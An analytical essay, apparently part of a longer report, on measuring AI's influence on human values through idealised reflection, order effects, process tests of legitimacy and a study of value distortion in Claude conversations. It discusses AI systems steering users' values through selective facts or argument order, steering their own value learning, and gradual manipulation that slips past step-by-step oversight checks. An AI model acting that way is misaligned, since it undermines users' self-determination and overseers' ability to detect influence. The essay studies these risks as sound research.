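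John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is one that real people can use. They compare their judgments about particular cases with general principles and revise both until they fit together. In the wide version, they also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them. Brandt objected that this might only make people's prejudices consistent. The same objection applies to AI's influence, since judgments that people picked up from a chatbot could also be consistent.

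In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied these ideas to a hypothetical superintelligent AI. He distinguished a person's decision from their volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It includes only the wishes on which these improved people would largely agree.

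Agreement here depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%. The essay gives no formula for comparing the strength of preferences, so whoever builds the system would have to choose one.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make the goal precise. The AI's goal would be defined by whatever a computer emulation of a human brain eventually decided, given an isolated environment and access to enormous computing power. Christiano didn't think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but considered it the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended theories based on ideal preferences as a direction for machine ethics.

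### Why not stop at what people want now?

According to these theories, people can be wrong about their own values. Someone may support a policy because of a false statistic, or oppose it because they have never pictured how it would affect people. An opinion poll counts both views as they stand, whereas idealised reflection would correct them.

This standard would also allow for moral progress. Yudkowsky points out that racial segregation on American buses is within living memory, and suggests that people may one day be horrified by something as normal today as keeping chimpanzees in cages. A standard based on present values would preserve such a practice. If idealised reflection worked perfectly, its result would not depend on when it was done, so honest attempts in 1996 and 2022 would reach the same view of same-sex marriage.

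The ideal-reflection standard also doesn't favour values for being free of AI. Ideal reflection would remove a false belief whether it came from a chatbot or a grandparent, and a good argument would survive no matter who made it. This is an advantage over the no-AI counterfactual, under which the man with the translation app would have to go back to distrusting his neighbours.

### Could one person take in every life?

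Full information must include more than facts from a book to show someone how to live. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Connie Rosati criticised theories that a person's good is what she would want if she fully grasped, in imagination as well as intellect, the ways her life could go. Such a person would need to know what it is like to be a nun, a soldier and a mother of five.

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. If the idealised person lives the possible lives one after another, her earlier lives will change how she experiences the later ones. After a career in a large city, she can't find out what village life is like for someone who has never left. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she has to compare the lives from some point of view, and there is no assurance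 that it will be a good one after the shock of remembering everything at once.

Norlin reports Rosati's argument that what is good for someone has to connect with what that person cares about. Someone who emerges from ideal reflection with thousands of lifetimes of memories may no longer care about the same things. Rosati also doubted that a single person could occupy all the necessary perspectives, because people always experience a life through a particular character and history. If the process replaces that character, the advice comes from a different person.

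Defenders can reply that few decisions need so much. Fred only has to know which box holds the diamond, and a voter deciding on a hospital closure can learn a lot from patients and nurses without becoming either. The reply seems right for modest improvements in information. It also works better for a society than for a single person, because a society's members have lived different lives and can tell one another about them. But they still have to weigh these reports, and a nurse and a taxpayer may weigh them differently even when they agree on every fact.

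### Choosing the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that this standard would be a problem even if human memory had no limits, because there are many ways to idealise a person. They may well lead to different values, and choosing among them already requires values. Someone has to decide whether the ideal self is calm or passionate, how much weight it gives to simple principles, and whether it thinks alone or argues with others.

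More information doesn't settle these choices. Someone torn between loyalty and fairness may be just as torn after learning every fact about the world. In physics, we can prefer methods of reasoning that have led to correct predictions. That test isn't available here, because on these theories there is no correct answer apart from what the ideal procedure produces. *Against Utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's paper, says that idealisers usually take the ideal response to constitute the moral fact instead of tracking it.

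Each person could choose their own procedure for reflection. But people can disagree about how to reflect as much as about anything else, and some would choose badly. A religious believer might want to reflect only with members of their own church, and would then never hear the objections that full information is supposed to include. If we overrule this choice because a wiser version of the believer would reject it, we need a procedure for identifying the wiser version, which is what we were looking for in the first place. Requiring people to endorse the procedure afterwards doesn't help much, because a thoroughly brainwashed person may also endorse the brainwashing.

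*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that learn how people prefer to resolve conflicts between values. Those preferences are also values, and people disagree about them too. The designer must either choose arbitrarily where to stop or keep searching for a higher standard without end.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. In his proposal, the extrapolation is only a starting procedure, and its first task would be to work out what procedure people would prefer. But he concedes that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard, and he accepts this as long as the results are good places to live. That is sensible for someone hoping to avoid disaster, but it leaves us without a single set of values for judging our present ones.

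### The same two arguments in a different order

Two careful processes of reflection can reach different conclusions from the same information. In an invented example, Nora is deciding how much an animal's suffering should count, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as a human's). She starts at 40. One argument, from the similarity of animal and human pain, supports 80. Another, that moral duties hold only between those who can owe each other something, supports 10.

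If an argument's conclusion is within 45 points of Nora's current view, she moves halfway towards it. If it is further away, she finds it absurd and takes that as a sign that the argument is flawed.

| Heard first | Start | After first argument | After second argument | Settled view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar pain | 40 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Mutual duties | 40 | 25 | 25 | 10 |

If Nora hears the pain argument first, she moves to 60. The other argument's conclusion is now 50 points away, so she rejects it, and she moves closer to 80 each time she thinks through both arguments again. If she hears the other argument first, she moves to 25, rejects the pain argument because its conclusion is 55 points away, and eventually settles at 10. In both cases she knows both arguments, and hearing them again won't change her mind.

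People often reject arguments because of where they lead, as Nora does, but this may look like a fault that an ideal thinker wouldn't have. Suppose that she instead always moves halfway to an argument's conclusion, however distant it is. If she keeps hearing the two arguments in turn, she ends up swinging between about 57 after the pain argument and 33 after the other. A third version of Nora could average the two conclusions and reach 45, whatever order she heard them in. But equal weights assume that the arguments are equally good, and she was trying to find out whether they are.

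Real people show effects of this kind. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts, and even which general principles they endorsed afterwards. This suggests that training in moral argument is not enough to prevent the effect, though the experiment lasted minutes and can't show whether a longer process would correct it.

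Because the order of arguments affects the outcome, ideal reflection also may not remove AI's earlier influence. Suppose a chatbot gave Nora the pain argument last year, so she begins the ideal process at 60. She will end at 80 even if the process presents the argument about duties first. Without the chatbot, that order would have taken her to 10. The chatbot's 20-point shift before reflection therefore leads to a 70-point difference afterward.

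### Where idealised people would agree

Reasonable procedures for reflection can disagree on some questions and still agree on others. Carlsmith notes that hardly any plausible idealised version of a person would want to spend their life eating bricks. If nearly every reasonable procedure leads people to reject a practice, that is strong evidence against it, even if they disagree about what should replace it.

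Yudkowsky's proposal includes a similar caution. It requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and the difference grows as the extrapolated people become harder for present people to understand. If our distant future selves would probably put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow, that may justify stopping people from destroying all of it, but not making everyone eat it. Where the extrapolation is unpredictable, the system should leave the options open and wait for people to decide.

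A developer could limit its use of idealised reflection to flagging policies that people would probably regret. Even then, it would matter whether people agreed with the warning after hearing it. Yudkowsky says that in everyday life we shouldn't claim to act on a friend's deeper wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and he distrusts a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests. An AI company that told people what they really wanted would deserve the same distrust.

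### When AI does some of the reflecting

Nobody can carry out ideal reflection unaided, so proposals of this kind usually give AI a large part in it. Wei Dai, an engineer who writes about AI safety, warned in 2018 that AI systems might unintentionally corrupt people's values while trying to help them. They could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, or put people in situations so unfamiliar that their moral intuitions would be almost random.

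How serious this is depends on what the AI contributes. Supplying facts is safest because people can check them. Fred can open box B and look, and a voter can check a statistic about hospital waiting times. But the AI also chooses which facts to present and how vividly to present them. Using only true statements, an assistant could describe one patient's death in detail and give the harm to other patients as a figure in a table. Voters who checked those statements would not learn what the assistant had left out. People on the other side of the issue would be more likely to notice, so they should have a chance to add facts of their own.

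An AI that supplies arguments has more influence because it can also choose their order. An assistant that understood Nora could lead her to 80 or to 10 using the same two sincere arguments, and it might have a reason to do so. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies AI systems that learn their values as they develop and might steer that learning towards values that suit them. The paper describes an "indifferent" agent without this incentive. Such an agent could still influence people by accident, as the simulated recommender systems did in the earlier work on path-specific objectives.

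The 2026 experiments described earlier suggest that an assistant's design matters a good deal, at least for a few weeks. Either chatbot in the study by Lyu and colleagues could have seemed like an aid to reflection, yet the two left their users with different moral outlooks. In the small study of self-reflection before group discussion, there was no sign that the AI guide steered people. Neither study shows where people would settle after years of reflection with an assistant.

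The riskiest case is an AI that only reports what people would conclude. Nobody reflects, so nobody can object halfway through that an argument seems wrong. Nobody can compare the report with the true result either, because the ideal process never takes place. Researchers could test the AI on shorter processes, for example by having it predict how an assembly's members will vote after four weekends. Accurate predictions would be encouraging, but they would be weak evidence that the AI could predict what people would conclude after a thousand years of thought. The report could also make itself true, since people who trust the AI may adopt a view because it has told them that their wiser selves hold it.

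AI moral advice already shows evidence of bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with samples of Americans on realistic dilemmas. The models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. The biases probably came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Newer models may do better on these dilemmas, but a developer who had relied on the models of that time to report the public's considered views would have got answers biased towards inaction.

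Christiano's isolated reflector would avoid some of these problems, because the AI can't persuade an emulated person who never meets it. But the AI still has to work out what that person would decide, which makes this a case of reporting. Christiano later preferred to have AI systems protect real people while those people deliberate, partly because someone in such a strange hypothetical might reach bad conclusions. Real people can say what they conclude, but they live alongside the AI that protects them, and it may influence their conclusions.

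### What could catch a biased process?

Developers could have several independently built AI systems assist with the same reflection and compare the results. The comparison would reveal a slant that one company had introduced, by accident or on purpose. It would reveal other errors only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes.

Suppose that three systems each give the wrong answer to 10% of yes-or-no questions about what people would conclude. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on

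3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of questions. Now suppose that each is still wrong 10% of the time, but that a shared bias misleads all three on the same 8% of questions. The majority is then wrong about 8.1% of the time, and adding more systems with the same bias can never bring this below 8%. On those questions the systems would agree unanimously, which would make people more confident in the wrong answer.

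The second assumption is closer to what researchers have found. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Most of the questions had known answers, and moral questions could be different. But the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested also had shared leanings on contested topics, such as gun control.

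Researchers could also test whether the process leads to the same results from different starting points. They could recruit people with opposing views, vary the order of the arguments, and open some discussions with the case for opinions that were common in 2021. This test would reveal Nora's problem, because one order leads to 80 and the other to 10. If people reached the same view from every starting point, AI's earlier influence on where they started would matter much less.

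Convergence can also be a sign of successful persuasion, however. Suppose an assistant moves everyone a fifth of the way towards its own position in each conversation. Two people who start 80 points apart will be

80 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.9 points

apart after 20 conversations, whatever the assistant's position is. To tell this from agreement based on good reasons, researchers would need groups with different assistants and groups with none, as in the trial of parallel assemblies. Even the groups without AI would miss a leaning that their members had already absorbed from it.

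People could also check the process themselves, either at the end or step by step. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The judge might stop progress as well as catastrophe. For example, an American from 1800 who saw the country in 2000 would have been shocked by many things, including interracial marriage, and might have answered no.

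Checking each step avoids asking people to judge a world they can't understand. Christiano has suggested asking people at short intervals, such as every hour, how much of what they value would be preserved if the person they have become replaced their earlier self. The AI's score is the product of the answers, together with a final judgment by the people at the end of the process. If someone is suddenly brainwashed, the score for that hour is close to zero, and good hours afterwards can't make up for it.

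Gradual change is harder to catch. If each hour costs 0.01% of what someone values, the share left after a year is

0.9999⁸⁷⁶⁰ ≈ 42%.

Nobody could notice a loss of 0.01%, so every hour people would report no loss, and the score would stay at 100%. Comparing each person with their self from a year ago, as well as from an hour ago, would help. But it would bring back some of the Last Judge's problem, because a year of real learning can also make someone hard for their earlier self to recognise. Christiano also requires whoever does the checking to understand any method of manipulation that the AI understands. That becomes harder to guarantee as AI systems become more capable.

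None of these checks would reliably catch a bias that all the systems share with the people checking them. The preference for inaction is a plausible example, since people have it too, though less strongly. The systems would agree with one another, the results would converge from every starting point, and each step would seem reasonable to the reviewers. Researchers could at least measure how large a bias has to be before anyone notices. They could secretly give every assistant in an experiment the same slight slant, with participants' consent to being misled. If the reviewers missed a slant that moved opinion by 5 points, a developer would know not to rely on their approval to rule out smaller shifts.

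## Can influence be judged by how values changed instead of how far?

The standards discussed so far all compare present values with some other set of values, whether past, predicted or ideal. Under a process test, a change in values is objectionable only if it came about in the wrong way. This test works fairly well for conversations that someone can examine, but less well for influence that reaches people indirectly. It also needs its own baseline, because somebody has to decide what influence is acceptable.

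### Three people who come to love jazz

In *Premise one* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann begins an account of this kind by arguing that human values are malleable. People can replace a value, as when a meat-eater becomes a vegetarian after rethinking the moral status of animals. They can add one, as when someone who prizes courage comes to prize compassion too. Or they can refine one, as when someone decides that honesty also rules out misleading people with true statements. Some apparent changes don't count as changes in values. For example, someone who wants a yellow box because it contains chocolates, and loses interest when the chocolates are gone, still values the same thing.

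Ammann's main argument is that people have limited minds and keep facing situations they have never considered. They can't have started with values about all of these, so some of their values must form later. An AI system that treated every change in values as damage would be protecting a fixed set of values that nobody has.

A workshop abstract of the argument, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, adds that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not. "Legitimate" here describes how a change came about, much as a government can be legitimate because of how it gained power and still have bad policies. The process matters because a change in someone's values also changes the standard they use to judge that change, as happened with Alice and her diet.

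Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the difference. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something his friend hears. He spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts until he loves it too. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system shows them many videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed.

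All three end up with the same value, so any objection must concern how they got there. On this account, the relevant difference is their degree of self-determination, meaning how far each person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any point. Elsa may have chosen to attend the first meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to choose. Finley is somewhere in between, because they could have closed the app but never set out to like jazz, and the system chose the videos largely for commercial reasons.

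An AI assistant could also help someone in Daniel's position, for example by explaining a kind of music or a religion that they want to understand. This help might change their values a great deal. The assistant's influence would then be large when measured against any earlier baseline, but it would pass a process test.

The test can also pass bad changes and fail good ones. Someone might come to despise a minority after months of free and careful reading, and that change would pass. A button that instantly made everyone peaceful would fail, because nobody could direct or stop the change. The test takes no account of outcomes, which Carroll and colleagues' test of unambiguous desirability at least compares.

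### Changes that AI prevents

The abstract's second requirement is that AI systems must not prevent legitimate changes in values. One reason is that a society would be oppressive if it arbitrarily stopped people from exploring new values, even if it left their existing values alone. Another, from Mill's defence of liberty, is that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

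AI could keep values from changing through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. Once a school sums up learning in a grade average, students and teachers focus on what the average measures. They notice less of the curiosity or wisdom it leaves out, so they have fewer chances to discover that it is a poor measure. Similarly, if George asks an AI assistant which hobby to take up and it considers only what he already values, he may never try anything that would change what he enjoys.

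This demand is an advantage over a snapshot baseline, which can itself hold values in place. But it is hard to enforce, because a change that never happened leaves no process to examine. To show that the assistant stopped George from coming to love pottery, we would need to know that he would have come to love it without the assistant, which is a no-AI counterfactual for one person. It would be easier to check whether the assistant leaves options open, for example by sometimes suggesting things unlike anything he has chosen before.

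### Would the person have objected?

Philosophers have developed a related test in historical theories of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, these theories hold that whether a person is autonomous depends on how they came to be the way they are. John Christman proposed a version in 1991, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

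- they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention
- their lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection
- their reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception

The first condition concerns how the desire developed, not whether the person likes the result. Elsa may be grateful to the cult, but under the second condition her gratitude isn't decisive. The conditions also cover influence that people didn't notice. Finley paid no attention to how the recommender chose its videos, but we can still ask whether Finley would have objected if they had.

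Researchers could put this question to people directly. After an experiment like the one by Velez and colleagues, they could tell participants about the covert persuasion and ask them whether they would have stopped it and whether they want to keep their current opinions. This method wouldn't require estimating what the public would think without AI.

However, the answers would come from people the chatbot had already influenced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general objection that a manipulated person's judgments about their own desires may be as tainted as the desires, and that testing those judgments by further judgments leads to an infinite regress. The usual reply is to add conditions on how people reflect. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, says that people must not endorse their values under conditions that effectively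 prevent reflection. An outsider can check for some of these conditions, such as isolation or threats, without relying on Elsa's opinion. But this catches only fairly drastic cases, and would miss a chatbot that always omits one side's best argument, since that doesn't prevent anyone from reflecting.

A stricter test that counted a value only if its history met an ideal of autonomy would exclude nearly everyone's values. The encyclopedia distinguishes this ideal, which perhaps nobody reaches, from the basic autonomy that most adults have. It also notes that people can be autonomous in general but not in one respect, like a smoker who can't quit. A developer could therefore question one opinion its product had produced without giving the people who hold it less say on everything else.

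### Fair principles for a whole society

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) judge what AI should be aligned with by the process that produced it. They argue that following human intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, gives AI systems too little guidance and has the wrong kind of justification. They propose principles that people reach through a fair process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly favours principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone affected negotiate the standards for each role an AI system plays.

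This approach doesn't require finding out what the public would value without AI. Suppose a society adopts a rule that assistants may not argue about elections unless a user asks. The rule can have authority because everyone affected had a fair say in it, even if all of them use AI.

But a process can follow fair rules on speaking and voting while the same assistant privately advises most of the participants. Whether the process is then unfair depends on how the assistant influenced them, so the collective test still relies on some version of the individual test.

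### A process test on 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came close to running a process test on real conversations. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, randomly sampled about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A stronger model then rated these from "none" to "severe" on several scales, so no researcher had to read users' conversations.

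One scale covers "value judgment distortion potential", meaning the risk that an AI's values will override the user's own. The rating is "none" if the AI helps users clarify what they value or offers several perspectives, or if it only supports judgments they have already made. It is "severe" if users systematically hand over their moral judgment, for example by saying they trust the AI's more than their own. Two other scales cover false beliefs and actions that don't express the user's values. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

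| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

At 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for value judgments would mean about 48,000 severe cases a day. In many of the worst cases, users repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and the AI gave confident verdicts. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest overall rates of potential distortion.

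These figures measure the risk of distortion. To count a case as actual distortion, Sharma and colleagues required evidence that a user had adopted a value from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. They excluded genuine moral learning, in which someone reflects on what the AI says and feels that the new view is their own. They also excluded people who changed their judgment because the AI had corrected a factual mistake. They found no actual value judgment distortion in the 1.5 million conversations.

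That is weak evidence that there were none. To be counted, the user had to express regret in the same conversation, but people often regret things later and don't go back to tell a chatbot. More importantly, someone whom an AI had completely converted would have no regrets. If Elsa's cult had worked through a chatbot, its most fully converted members would not have been counted. The criteria can also err in the other direction. They treat "I've decided" as a sign of ownership and "you convinced me" as a sign of distortion, but someone who has just heard a good argument might well say "you convinced me."

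The rates of potential distortion are uncertain too. To check the stronger model, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. The model's rating matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a weak test, because a model that rated everything "mild" would pass it in every case that wasn't severe.

With such rare events, even a tiny error rate matters. Suppose that only 1 conversation in 5,000 is really severe, and that the model finds all of these but also wrongly flags 1 in 3,600 of the others. It would then report a rate of about

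1/5,000 + 1/3,600 ≈ 1/2,100,

which matches the published figure, although more than half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. A check on 50 conversations could not detect errors that rare. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn against treating their rates as precise. The screening also missed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and the researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next.

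The study shows why users' approval is a poor test of legitimacy. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more favourable ratings than average. Anthropic also stresses that users sought these verdicts and that Claude did not push them. This is an awkward case for the standard of self-determination because these users, like Daniel, started the process and could stop whenever they wanted, but they asked for a finished judgment instead of working towards their own as he did.

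### Influence that leaves no conversation

AI can influence people who never talk to it. They may only read posts that AI has altered, like those in the work by Tsirtsis and colleagues. A record of the writer's session would show a request for better wording and a slightly altered post, which nobody would think to flag. Readers would see only a friend's opinion. Sharma and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which opinionated language models shifted the views people expressed in writing. They would class this as action distortion, because the text no longer expresses what the writer thinks. But that describes the effect on the writer, and a reader who changes their mind seems to have been persuaded in the ordinary way.

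Asking readers whether they would have objected doesn't help much. Few would care about one post that AI had moved by 3 points on a 100-point scale, though they might care about a year of such posts.

It makes more sense to test whether the writing tool shows writers where it has changed their meaning and lets them easily reject those changes. This requires comparing the tool's version with the original draft, so the draft serves as a baseline. It is a much better baseline than an estimate of public opinion without AI, because the writer still has the draft.

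### Acceptable changes with a result nobody chose

Even if every individual change is legitimate, the overall result may be something nobody chose. In an invented example, a thousand parents in a town each ask the same assistant how strict to be with their children. It gives each of them balanced advice, they think it over, and most settle on much the same approach. No parent has reason to complain, but the town now has less variety in how parents raise children, and the children are less likely to see an alternative to the way they were raised.

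Other social patterns arise in this way. In Thomas Schelling's model of housing, neighbourhoods become sharply segregated even though each household only wants to avoid being in a small minority. Inspecting the households' decisions one at a time would not reveal the segregation.

Sharma and colleagues cite two studies in which AI assistance made people's work more alike. To show the same effect on values, researchers would have to compare the present variety of views with the variety before AI or without it, so they would again have to choose a baseline. A society could still use a fair collective process to decide what to do about such uniformity. It might, for example, support several assistants with different leanings, as some countries support a range of newspapers.

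### When AI has shaped the test

AI may also change what people mean by self-determination. People who have always asked a chatbot for moral advice may see this as a normal way to make up their minds. If researchers asked them whether they would have objected to the chatbot's influence, they would sincerely say no. As with adaptive preferences, researchers couldn't tell from these people's contentment whether they had lost anything.

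In the disempowerment study, AI played a small part in setting the standard for judging AI's influence. To set the boundaries between severity levels, a Claude model invented examples for a researcher to judge, stopping only when it classed the boundary as clear. Another Claude model then applied the resulting rules to conversations with Claude. There is no sign that this biased the results, but other people, including some who rarely use chatbots, could usefully label the same kinds of conversation without AI's help.

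Another option is to use only standards from before chatbots, such as Christman's 1991 conditions. This would be a snapshot baseline for autonomy, with the usual weakness of preventing people from improving the standard.

### Is normal influence a baseline?

Nobody objects to all influence, so a process test has to separate acceptable influence from the rest. Theorists of coercion faced the same problem. The verdict on Nozick's 1969 slave owner case, described earlier, depends on whether the baseline is the expected course of events or the morally required one.

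In *Coercion* (1987), Wertheimer discussed a man in a boat who finds someone drowning and proposes a rescue for $10,000. This is an offer when compared with what would have happened if the man had not come along. But if he has a duty to rescue the drowning person for free, he is threatening to withhold something he owes. Wertheimer argued that whether a proposal is coercive, in the sense that frees people from their agreements, depends on what the person making it has a right to do.

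Finley's feed raises the same question. If most feeds promote whatever keeps people watching, Finley's was not unusual, but the company that runs it may still have wronged its users if companies owe people a feed that does not exploit compulsive habits.

The expected baseline is easier to observe than a moral one, but it changes with common practice. If covert persuasion by assistants became common, it would count as normal influence and pass the test. A moral baseline does not change just because companies change their behaviour, but people have to agree on it. A moral baseline also makes the test partly circular. If influence is illegitimate because it breaches a duty, calling it illegitimate can't explain why the duty exists. Someone who thinks covert persuasion is wrong has to argue for that separately.

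The disempowerment study uses both kinds of baseline. Its instructions define value judgment distortion as a shift away from users' "authentic values", which the researchers admit they usually cannot observe. It also has a standard for good advice that is stricter than normal human behaviour. In one of its examples, a user admits to ignoring someone after three dates and asks whether this was wrong. The AI says that it was disrespectful and immature, and the conversation counts as mild potential distortion. Many friends would say the same, and few people would accuse them of distorting anyone's values. There may be good reasons to expect more restraint from an assistant that talks to millions of people, but they are moral reasons, which no survey of normal influence would supply.

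A process test therefore still needs a baseline, but for how companies and their AI systems should treat people rather than for what people should value. People can often agree on that more easily. For example, people who disagree about abortion could all support a rule that an assistant must disclose when it has been instructed to argue for one side, and a regulator could enforce that rule without knowing what anyone would have believed without the assistant.
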